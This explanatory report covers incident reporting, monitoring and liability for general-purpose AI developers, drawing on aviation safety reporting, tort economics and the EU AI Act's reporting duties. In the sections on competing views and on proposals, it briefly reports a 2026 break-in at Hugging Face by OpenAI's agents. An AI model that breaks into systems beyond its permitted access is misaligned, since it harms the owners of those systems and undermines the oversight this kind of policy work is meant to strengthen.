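# Incident reporting and liability after release for developers of general-purpose AI

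## Developers, deployers and what the law can do after release

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many kinds of tasks and that many products and services build on. The company that trains the model and then releases it or uses it internally is its developer, which European Union law calls the "provider". A deployer is a company, public body or person that puts the model to a particular use, often inside a product of its own. Once the model is in use, the law can require its developer to monitor how it behaves, report when it goes wrong, and pay for harm. Legislatures and courts have only begun to decide how much of each to require.

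### From training to use

Much of the difficulty comes from how the models are made. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the process. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, and a modern one consists of a vast array of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights more or less at random, then runs a learning algorithm over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The algorithm gives the model the opening of a passage, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. After many repetitions, the developer has a model that only predicts text.

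A general-purpose AI model's useful skills come from further training. People, or other models, write examples of good answers for it to imitate, and a scoring system rewards answers that human raters prefer or that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. The developer then adds ordinary software around the model: standing instructions (the "system prompt") and connections to tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal, which let the model carry out tasks as an agent. Nobody chooses a model's weights the way programmers write conventional software, line by line, and the model is largely opaque even to the people who trained it. This complicates any later inquiry into what the developer ought to have known.

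The most capable models usually reach the public through paid access. Users type into a website, and deployers connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the developer's computers and returns the answers. A deployer can write its own system prompt and can often further train a customised copy on its own data, but the developer keeps control of the weights. As Ramakrishnan points out, the developer can therefore monitor for suspicious requests, restrict some abilities to users who prove their age or profession, and cut off a customer.

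Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A deployer can then run the model on its own machines, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor requests to the model or recall the copies. Developers also use models internally, sometimes long before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. Internal use can cause harm even though it involves no sale or customer, so a law that takes effect only when a product goes on the market will not cover it.

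The maker of a single-use product, such as an AI system that reads scans for signs of one disease, trains it on medical data for that purpose and knows roughly who will operate it, on which patients, and what a mistake looks like. A medical regulator already oversees the product, and in the United States device makers must report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that new abilities may be discovered only after deployment, along with kinds of incident that nobody had planned for.

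### Hazard, near miss and harm event

Suppose a pharmacy chain pays for access to a general-purpose model and builds it into a chat service for customers. When the model calculates a child's dose from body weight, it occasionally fails to convert pounds to kilograms and recommends about 2.2 times the correct dose.

The flaw is a hazard, Wei and Heim's term for any condition or ability of a system that makes it capable of doing harm. It exists before anyone has asked about a child, and the developer might find it by testing. When the pharmacy chain opens its service to the public, the hazard is in an environment where it can hurt someone, which safety engineers call a hazardous situation. Then a father asks about his daughter's medicine and gets the wrong figure, but the pharmacist at the counter notices and corrects it. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not,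 generally because of some circumstance outside the system's control. A harm event occurs a week later, when a mother who already has the medicine at home follows the same advice and her son ends up in hospital.

Wei and Heim call hazards and hazardous situations "issues", and near misses and harm events "incidents". An issue is a condition that may last for months, whereas an incident happens at a particular time to particular people. In the pharmacy example, the two incidents reveal the same thing about the model, and their outcomes differed only because of the pharmacist.

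Definitions of "incident" vary, however. *Name it to tame it*, an explanation of definitions drawn up by experts for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and calls events that could plausibly lead to such harm "AI hazards". The father's visit to the pharmacy is thus an incident under Wei and Heim's definition but a hazard under the OECD's. A law that requires companies to report "incidents" may therefore cover much more or much less than it appears to, depending on which definition its drafters had in mind.

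### Three legal tools

Monitoring is the planned collection and review of evidence about how a model behaves in use. In the pharmacy example, the developer might sample conversations about medicines, or the pharmacy chain might log every correction its staff make and send the log to the developer. Good monitoring can catch the flaw before it hurts anyone. A reporting duty requires whoever learns of the problem to tell someone else, usually a public authority and often by a deadline. Which problems must be reported depends on what triggers the duty. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company in the United States that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to make it public if no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or sector-specific rule is involved.

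Liability depends on an injured person suing for compensation. A claim normally requires an injury, so the mother has a possible claim, but the father, whose daughter was unharmed, has none. Near misses and undiscovered hazards do not reach the courts, however informative they are.

What the mother would have to prove depends on the standard of liability. Steven Shavell (2008) describes two basic standards in *Liability for Accidents*. Under negligence, the party that caused the harm pays only if it took less care than the law required, known as due care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and according to Ramakrishnan it is the only kind of tort liability (liability for wrongful injury, as distinct from breach of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Courts apply strict liability mainly to especially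 dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and generally require that the activity also be uncommon. Shavell criticises this requirement in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*.

Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes. Some of its rules are strict, and others resemble negligence. In the United States, it is uncertain whether product liability covers AI models. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. So the boy's family might have to show that the developer tested the model carelessly, that the model was defective, or only that its answer caused the poisoning.

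### Liability or regulation?

Shavell uses simple algebra to explain why a duty to pay after the event should make a model safer beforehand. A firm spends *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident causes harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

Suppose another round of dosage tests costs $100,000 and lowers the chance of a $10 million harm from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The tests are worth running because they reduce expected harm by $200,000, from $300,000 to $100,000. A strictly liable developer will run them because it bears the cost of both care and accidents. A developer liable only for negligence will also run them if courts treat such tests as part of due care, because skipping them would expose it to damages. Under either rule, a court has to establish the harm and its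 cause, but under negligence it must also determine how much care was right and how much the developer took.

This result assumes that the firm knows its own risks, victims always sue, defendants can always pay, and courts cost nothing. The usual alternative is regulation, in which a public authority sets safety requirements in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether it may escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

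When a firm understands its activity better than any official could, that is a reason to rely on liability, which lets the firm choose its own precautions and charges it for the harm that results. The best technical expertise in AI sits inside a few companies, which favours liability, but even the developers do not fully understand their models. Knowledge of the harm is also scattered. In the pharmacy example, the developer can examine the model, the pharmacy chain hears the complaints, and only the family sees what happened to the child. A reporting duty also gives officials more knowledge, because an authority that receives reports from every developer may come to see patterns that no single company can.

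The second factor is what economists call the judgment-proof problem. A company with assets of $50 billion that risks causing $500 billion of harm can lose only the $50 billion, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to be careful or to hold back. A large developer could pay damages for the poisoned child, but the harm from a biological attack carried out with a model's help might exceed its assets. Ramakrishnan counts biological catastrophe among the most salient risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Regulation does not depend on the company's wealth in the same way, because it can require precautions before any harm occurs.

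An injurer may also escape suit because nobody traces the harm to it. Shavell's example is pollution of uncertain origin. Similarly, a parent may know the pharmacy's brand but have never heard of the company whose model it uses. If the injurer pays in only a fraction *q* of cases, its expected payment for harm *h* is only *qh*. Courts can in principle correct for this by multiplying damages by 1/*q*, so that an injurer who is caught one time in four pays four times the harm, but they would need a reasonable estimate of *q*. Higher damages also don't help when each loss is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, because nobody sues, even if the losses add up to a large sum across millions of users.

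Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, litigants' time and other expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. He argues that ordinary insurance would compensate victims more cheaply, so the case for liability must rest largely on the care it encourages. But liability generates costs only when someone is harmed, whereas inspectors, filings and monitoring cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

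Shavell concluded that society's practice of leaving everyday accidents mainly to liability, while regulating activities with large hazards to health or the environment, was broadly rational. A companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), showed why the two usually work better together. Regulators never have perfect information, and those who cause harm may escape suit or be unable to pay, which weakens liability, so each approach makes up for some of what the other lacks.

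General-purpose models are hard to place in that division because the same model can give one family the wrong dosage and help someone else attack a hospital network. Sorting by activity therefore does not settle which system should govern the developer, and people now disagree about how to combine the systems.

### The competing views

One approach, modelled on aviation and medicine, centres on reporting. Developers would share incidents, including near misses, so that others can learn from them. The European Union bases its approach on product safety and imposes duties to monitor and report. Laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on disclosure, and proposals in Congress would back it with stronger government checks.

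Those who want courts to decide liability disagree about the standard. Some would hold developers liable even when they were careful, some would hold them liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, and others would treat the model as a product that can be defective. Another proposal would give developers who publish their safety tests a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions.

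These views differ on four questions. Would current legal reporting thresholds cover the incidents that matter, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models? How much does testing before release prove about how a model behaves in use? Does the threat of lawsuits discourage developers from looking for dangers and reporting them? When one model has thousands of deployers, who should be held responsible for the harm?

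## The case for reporting incidents so that others can learn from them

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

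People who want AI law to centre on reporting are trying to close the same gap. In the pharmacy example, the near miss will never reach a court. If the developer had learned of the pharmacist's correction that day, it would have had a week to fix the fault before the boy was poisoned. If a public authority had also learned of it, other developers could have checked their own models for the same error.

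### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme. It soon handed the work of receiving and analysing the reports to NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. Unlike the FAA, NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular containing the current rules, explains that NASA's role was meant to guarantee anonymity and so bring in more information.

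Anyone may report, though most reports come from pilots, cabin crew, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers. A pilot who drops below her assigned altitude because of a confusing chart, for example, describes what happened on a paper or online form, with her name and contact details on a strip at the top. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Two analysts, from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen the report within five working days, decide how urgently to deal with it, and group it with any other reports of the same event. An analyst may phone her to clarify details. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the strip to her as a dated receipt without keeping a copy, and destroys the original report. It adds a selection of the anonymised reports to a public database.

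If the chart could mislead other crews, NASA sends an alert to whoever can correct it, but NASA cannot require a correction. In 2023 it sent an alert about two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA arranged a correction.

The pilot gets two kinds of protection. The FAA will not ask NASA for her report and may not use it to penalise her. If the FAA learns of the lapse another way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence as long as she meets four conditions. She must have broken the rule inadvertently. The event must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence on her part. The FAA must not have found her in violation in the previous five years, and she must have sent her report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it. NASA passes reports of crimes and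 accidents to the authorities with names attached.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,846 in February 2026. By that April it had received more than 2.3 million reports in total and issued more than 8,150 alerts. The reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks during critical phases of flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the crashes that were prevented, so the case for ASRS rests on particular fixes like these rather than on a measured fall in accidents.

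NASA also runs a similar system for American railways, with much less success. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Copying the rules of ASRS is therefore not enough. The FAA involved the aviation industry early in the design of ASRS, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with the unions. AI companies have almost no unions, and competition has made them reluctant to share technical information about their models. The protection is also more useful to a pilot, who could lose a licence, than to a company. A developer that reports a near miss may worry less about a fine than about how its rivals and customers will react.

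### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The table lists the main options for each and what ASRS does.

| Design choice | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties, governments | Anyone, but mostly aviation workers, to NASA |
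| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm event | Anything short of an accident |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with names then removed |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, research and a public database |

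They then examined how nine American industries had made these choices: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The policy goal constrains most of the other choices. A system meant to hold companies accountable for past harm usually needs compulsory reports and a regulator that can act on them. Learning depends on people describing their own mistakes, which they will do less often if the recipient can fine them. A regulator may also be reluctant to invite reports that reflect badly on its own work.

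Systems that pursue both goals are therefore rare, and Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may have to build a separate system for each. Aviation already has separate systems, since airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, while their crews can report to NASA in confidence.

Reporting for accountability also has benefits. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. But a company required to report a breach has little reason to write more than the law requires, and other companies often need the extra detail to avoid the same failure.

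### Near misses and coverage

Near misses are useful partly because they are so common. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues (2016), which Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18 per cent minor or temporary harm, and 82 per cent none. *Descriptive Epidemiology of Safety Events at an Academic Medical Center* found a similar pattern at an American hospital between 2014 and 2016, where only 37 of 27,315 reported events involving patients (0.14 per cent) led to death or permanent harm.

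But both studies counted reports, and people do not report incidents at random. *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital*, which covers a South African hospital from 2018 to 2021, found almost the reverse. Of 200 reported incidents, 72.5 per cent had caused harm and only 9.5 per cent were near misses. That hospital received 4.4 reports per 10,000 patient-days, while the American one received roughly 416. The two hospitals no doubt differ in many other ways, but a plausible explanation is that where people seldom report, they mainly report what went badly wrong. A new AI reporting system might also receive few reports in its first few years, most of them about incidents that caused harm.

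Even patchy reporting can give warning of a flaw before it causes harm, if near misses are common enough. The highest estimate that Wei and Heim cite is 300 near misses for every harm event. Suppose that this ratio held for some flaw in a model, that the events came in random order, and that people reported 1 per cent of near misses. There would be an average of three reported near misses for each harm event, and so a three-in-four chance that a report arrived before the first harm. With only ten near misses per harm event, the chance would fall to one in eleven, and people would have to report 30 per cent of near misses to bring it back to three in four. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and it probably varies a great deal between kinds of failure.

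The number of reports also depends on how many of the people who see incidents have a way to report them. For example, Wei and Heim cite an estimate by Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife expert, that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and birds or other animals. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added information to another 7 per cent.

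The 91 per cent figure cannot apply to all wildlife strikes. Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015), which describes Dolbeer's findings, gives an overall reporting rate of 47 per cent for 2009 to 2013, up from 42 per cent in the previous five years. According to AIN's *Wildlife Strike Reports Continue Increase* (2015), Dolbeer still concluded that reporting did not need to be mandatory, because there were enough reports to track national trends. That is reasonable for bird strikes, which happen so often that reports of half of them will show which species and airports are the problem. It is less reassuring for incidents like the near miss before the TWA crash, because there may be only one such warning, and a system that captures half of all incidents has an even chance of missing it.

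More reports do not necessarily mean more danger. Reported wildlife strikes on aircraft rose from 1,851 in 1990 to 11,399 in 2013, yet the number that caused damage fell by 21 per cent after peaking in 2000. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) records 22,372 strikes in 2024, of which only 4 per cent involved damage. NASA similarly warns that figures from its Aviation Safety Reporting System depend on who knows about the system and is willing to use it, and that they give only a lower limit on how often something happens. Ranking AI developers by number of reported incidents could therefore penalise the company that looked hardest for them.

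People who notice a fault in an AI system may have no direct contact with its developer. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers reported faulty products to the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time, to the manufacturer 26 per cent and to a government agency 10 per cent. With open-weight (downloadable) models, the developer may not see the incidents at all. Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should extend along the whole chain of deployment.

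### What public databases can supply

Volunteers already collect reports of AI incidents. Editors of the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, review submitted news stories and group those about the same event. By September 2023 the database held 2,813 reports of 547 incidents (Lee Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*). A similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, had more than 1,100 entries on incidents and controversies. Researchers have used such databases to develop categories of harm, and anyone can look up examples of what has gone wrong with a particular kind of system.

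The two databases' main weakness is that they depend on journalists finding out about incidents. In 1974 a newspaper would have had little reason to write about an airliner that landed safely, and the pharmacist's correction would not make the news either. News stories also rarely contain the logs, system prompt or model version that an engineer would need to trace the cause. The databases classify harm differently, which makes their entries hard to compare. Neither can be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody submits stories about the times when a system worked.

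Wei and Heim add that these databases lack support from industry and government, unlike an American directory of dam incidents, which draws on federal programmes, professional organisations and engineers.

### Proposals for AI

In their paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lee Dixon and Frase propose a hybrid reporting system. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could report what they had seen or suffered. A single authority would set minimum requirements for the information in each report, and other agencies would adapt them to their own fields. Lee Dixon and Frase also recommend setting up an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, and recording technical data automatically, as aircraft flight recorders do.

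To support mandatory reporting, Lee Dixon and Frase point to the American road safety regulator. It investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After ordering companies in 2021 to report crashes, it recorded 522 involving automated driving systems of various levels in less than two years. The comparison is loose, because it sets investigations against reports and the number of such cars was growing. Still, the twelvefold rise suggests that the regulator had been missing many crashes.

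GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI in September 2026, responds to that summer's break-in at Hugging Face. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules require neither an independent outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The brief makes seven recommendations:

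1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents.
5. Specify what data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

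The first of these is unusual, since reporting systems for near misses tend to be voluntary. But *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, lists a precedent, an FAA system that requires pilots and controllers to report near collisions in the air. The harder problem is that a compulsory report to a regulator combines learning with accountability, which Wei and Heim's nine industries mostly keep separate. The safe harbour would have to protect developers enough to make them candid, without shielding them from the consequences of serious carelessness.

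The leading developers have begun to share information with one another under a voluntary agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025 (Frontier Model Forum, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information on flaws in their models (such as ways around safeguards), attempts to gain access to the models or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use this information only for safety and security, and the Forum designed the arrangement to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

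This is the kind of channel the airlines lacked in 1974, but it is narrow. The Forum limits it to the most serious risks distinctive to frontier AI, which probably excludes a dosage error, and it does not include developers or deployers outside the six companies. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but does not say what they were. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an outside assessment, described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear.

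### Too many reports?

A low threshold for reporting could overwhelm whoever receives the reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions would produce so many reports that serious ones become harder to find, and it wants companies to share most near misses voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues, who have a similar worry, would begin with mandatory reports of a few clearly defined, severe events and voluntary reports of everything else, then widen the requirements as the authority gains experience.

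NASA can handle the reports it receives through ASRS, even though the threshold for reporting is very low. In February 2026 it issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports that arrived that month. Its analysts categorise every report but select only some for detailed analysis, so an unimportant report takes a few minutes of an expert's time. A threshold this low would be harder to manage for AI. Most people who write to NASA work in aviation and have some idea of what is dangerous, whereas users of a chat service might report every wrong or annoying answer. A single flaw in a popular model could also lead thousands of deployers to send the same report.

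One remedy is to filter reports in stages. Wei and Heim describe a five-level system for reporting pesticide incidents in the United States, in which local and state systems pass information up to national ones. In the pharmacy example, the developer might look for patterns across all its customers' correction logs and send the public authority a single report about the dosage flaw.

However, that arrangement would let the developer decide what the authority hears. When unclear rules left American car makers to judge which documents about safety defects to hand over, some denied that the defects existed or were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same faults that the regulator had identified. A staged system therefore also needs to let other people, such as a pharmacist or one of the developer's own engineers, report directly to the authority.

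## The case for product-safety duties: monitoring and reporting in the European Union

European product-safety law requires sellers to monitor their products and report incidents, rather than relying on pilots, pharmacists or engineers to volunteer reports. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, must plan how to collect evidence of the pump's performance in hospitals, report deaths and serious injuries by fixed deadlines, and correct or withdraw a faulty pump. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, the maker must monitor the pump throughout its lifetime.

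Supporters of similar rules for AI argue that no test before sale can reproduce everything that patients, staff and other software will do to a product. Only the seller can gather complaints from every customer and then change the product. Unlike liability, a duty to monitor does not depend on anyone suing.

Product-safety law assumes that a product has an intended purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. The EU's AI Act of 2024 therefore creates two sets of duties, one for whoever sells an AI system for a high-risk purpose and one for the developers of the most capable models, and a single failure can trigger both.

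### Monitoring and reporting for high-risk systems

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates and that needs an outside check before sale, as many medical devices do. It also lists sensitive uses that generally count as high-risk, in fields such as recruitment, credit, education and policing. The "provider" of a high-risk system is the company that sells it under its own name, which may be only a customer of the developer whose model it uses.

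Article 72 requires the provider to collect data from deployers and other sources on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to analyse it. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. It must also write a monitoring plan. The Commission was going to prescribe a binding template for the plan, but an amendment in July 2026 replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The change gives companies more flexibility, but authorities may find the plans harder to compare.

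Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*).

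The list does not include near misses. Medical-device law is broader because its definition also covers incidents that might have led to death or serious injury. The maker of an infusion pump may have to report an overdose that a nurse stopped in time, but Article 73 would not require the seller of an AI system to report a comparable near miss. A good monitoring system under Article 72 would record near misses, but the article does not require the provider to report them to anyone.

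Once the provider establishes that its system caused a serious incident, or probably did, it must report immediately. The final deadline is two to 15 days, depending on the harm, after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows an incomplete first report. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The national authority has seven days from the first notification to take appropriate measures.

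The Commission had to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. A notice from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, already gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems but still describes the guidance as a draft.

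The accompanying form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the dates when the incident happened, when it was detected and when the "manufacturer" realised that it was reportable. An authority could use the last two to see how long a company spent deciding whether it had to report. The form uses "manufacturer", the term in medical-device law, instead of the AI Act's "provider", which suggests that the drafters followed the older system closely.

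### When the high-risk duties begin

The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The July amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not expressly postpone them.

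Observers disagree about when these duties apply. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* treats both articles as applying since August 2026. Its *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that the Omnibus brought the duties forward for AI in most regulated products, which had until August 2027 under the original Act. Latvijas Banka, by contrast, dates the reporting duty from December 2027 or August 2028.

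Article 73 seems better read as applying from the later dates. The postponed part of Chapter III contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, and it is hard to apply a duty to high-risk systems before that test takes effect. The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111 so that the Act generally covers a high-risk system sold before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Every system now on the market was sold before those dates, so even if Article 73 is formally in force, it may not apply to any of them.

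Article 111 will matter long after 2027 because it exempts high-risk systems if the first unit of the same type and model reached the market before the Act's rules for them apply. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act delays let high-risk systems dodge oversight* calls this lack of retroactive effect a structural gap. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could go on selling the same design for years without monitoring it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. How much the gap matters depends partly on what counts as a significant change, which ends the exemption. Companies often replace the general-purpose model inside a product, and if each replacement counts, few products will stay exempt for long.

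The Omnibus moves most of the Act's requirements for AI in machines into machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent monitoring and reporting duties to that law by 2 August 2028.

### Duties on the model's developer

The second track has not been delayed. The National Law Review notes that the Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) describes as models with very advanced computing capabilities that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in several American state laws.

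Article 55(1)(c) requires the developer of such a model to track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article sets no deadlines, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

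The Code suggests monitoring methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Signatories also promise to give independent evaluators free access to the model, in some cases including a version with few safeguards. They look for incidents in police reports, the press, research papers and incident databases, and they make it easier for deployers and users to report them. These measures go further than waiting for complaints, though much of what they require depends on what a developer considers "adequate".

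Deadlines under the Code largely match those of Article 73. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them.

| Kind of harm | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals | 2 days | No separate deadline |
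| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Not listed as such | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day category is the main addition. Article 3(49) was written for AI systems and does not mention break-ins or stolen weights, which are among the most obvious dangers from a frontier model. The reporting deadlines also start differently under the Code, running from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm.

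A developer then updates its report at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The developer has to describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's role, the likely root cause and its own response, as well as related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn about near misses from these reports, but only after a serious incident.

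The Commission has a separate template for these reports, but act legal criticises it for lacking a clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The draft form for high-risk systems has such a field. Developers may group similar incidents into one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. This should reduce duplicate reports.

### A death in a hospital

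Suppose a software company uses a general-purpose model with systemic risk to build a tool that summarises patients' records and suggests treatment. The tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary. A doctor relies on the summary and prescribes penicillin, and the patient dies.

The hospital is the deployer, and the software company is the provider of the high-risk system. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the hospital should tell the company within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Software that helps doctors choose a treatment is normally a medical device, and Article 73 limits AI Act reports for such devices to breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The company therefore reports the death to the national authority under the Medical Device Regulation, again within ten days, and this duty already applies regardless of the AI Act's start date.

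If a tool were high-risk only because of its use and no equivalent reporting law covered it, the company would instead report the death under Article 73, once that duty applies. If the company had also developed the underlying model, the report would normally go to the AI Office rather than a national authority. The Omnibus made that change so that one supervisor could examine both the model and the system, but it excluded medical devices.

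The model's developer, meanwhile, may not know about the death, since the Act does not expressly require the software company to tell it. Suppose the company takes three weeks to establish that the model, rather than its own database, left out the allergy, and then informs the developer. The developer then has ten days to report, so the AI Office might receive its first report on day 31, three weeks after the device authority received one.

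That delay matters because the two authorities are looking at different products. The device authority can order a correction to one tool. The AI Office can ask whether the same model is dropping allergies from summaries in other hospitals, but only the developer is certain to be able to alert it to the possible problem. National authorities must pass serious incidents reported under Article 73 to the Commission, but a death reported only under device law may not reach it by that route. Requiring providers of high-risk systems to notify the model's developer within a few days would close much of this gap. The patient's family would have to seek compensation separately under national law, including the rules that implement the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

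### Enforcement and the first investigations

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Where the same company makes both the model and the system built on it, the Omnibus generally gives the AI Office further powers over the system. The Office can inspect premises, order the company to preserve data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until the company complies.

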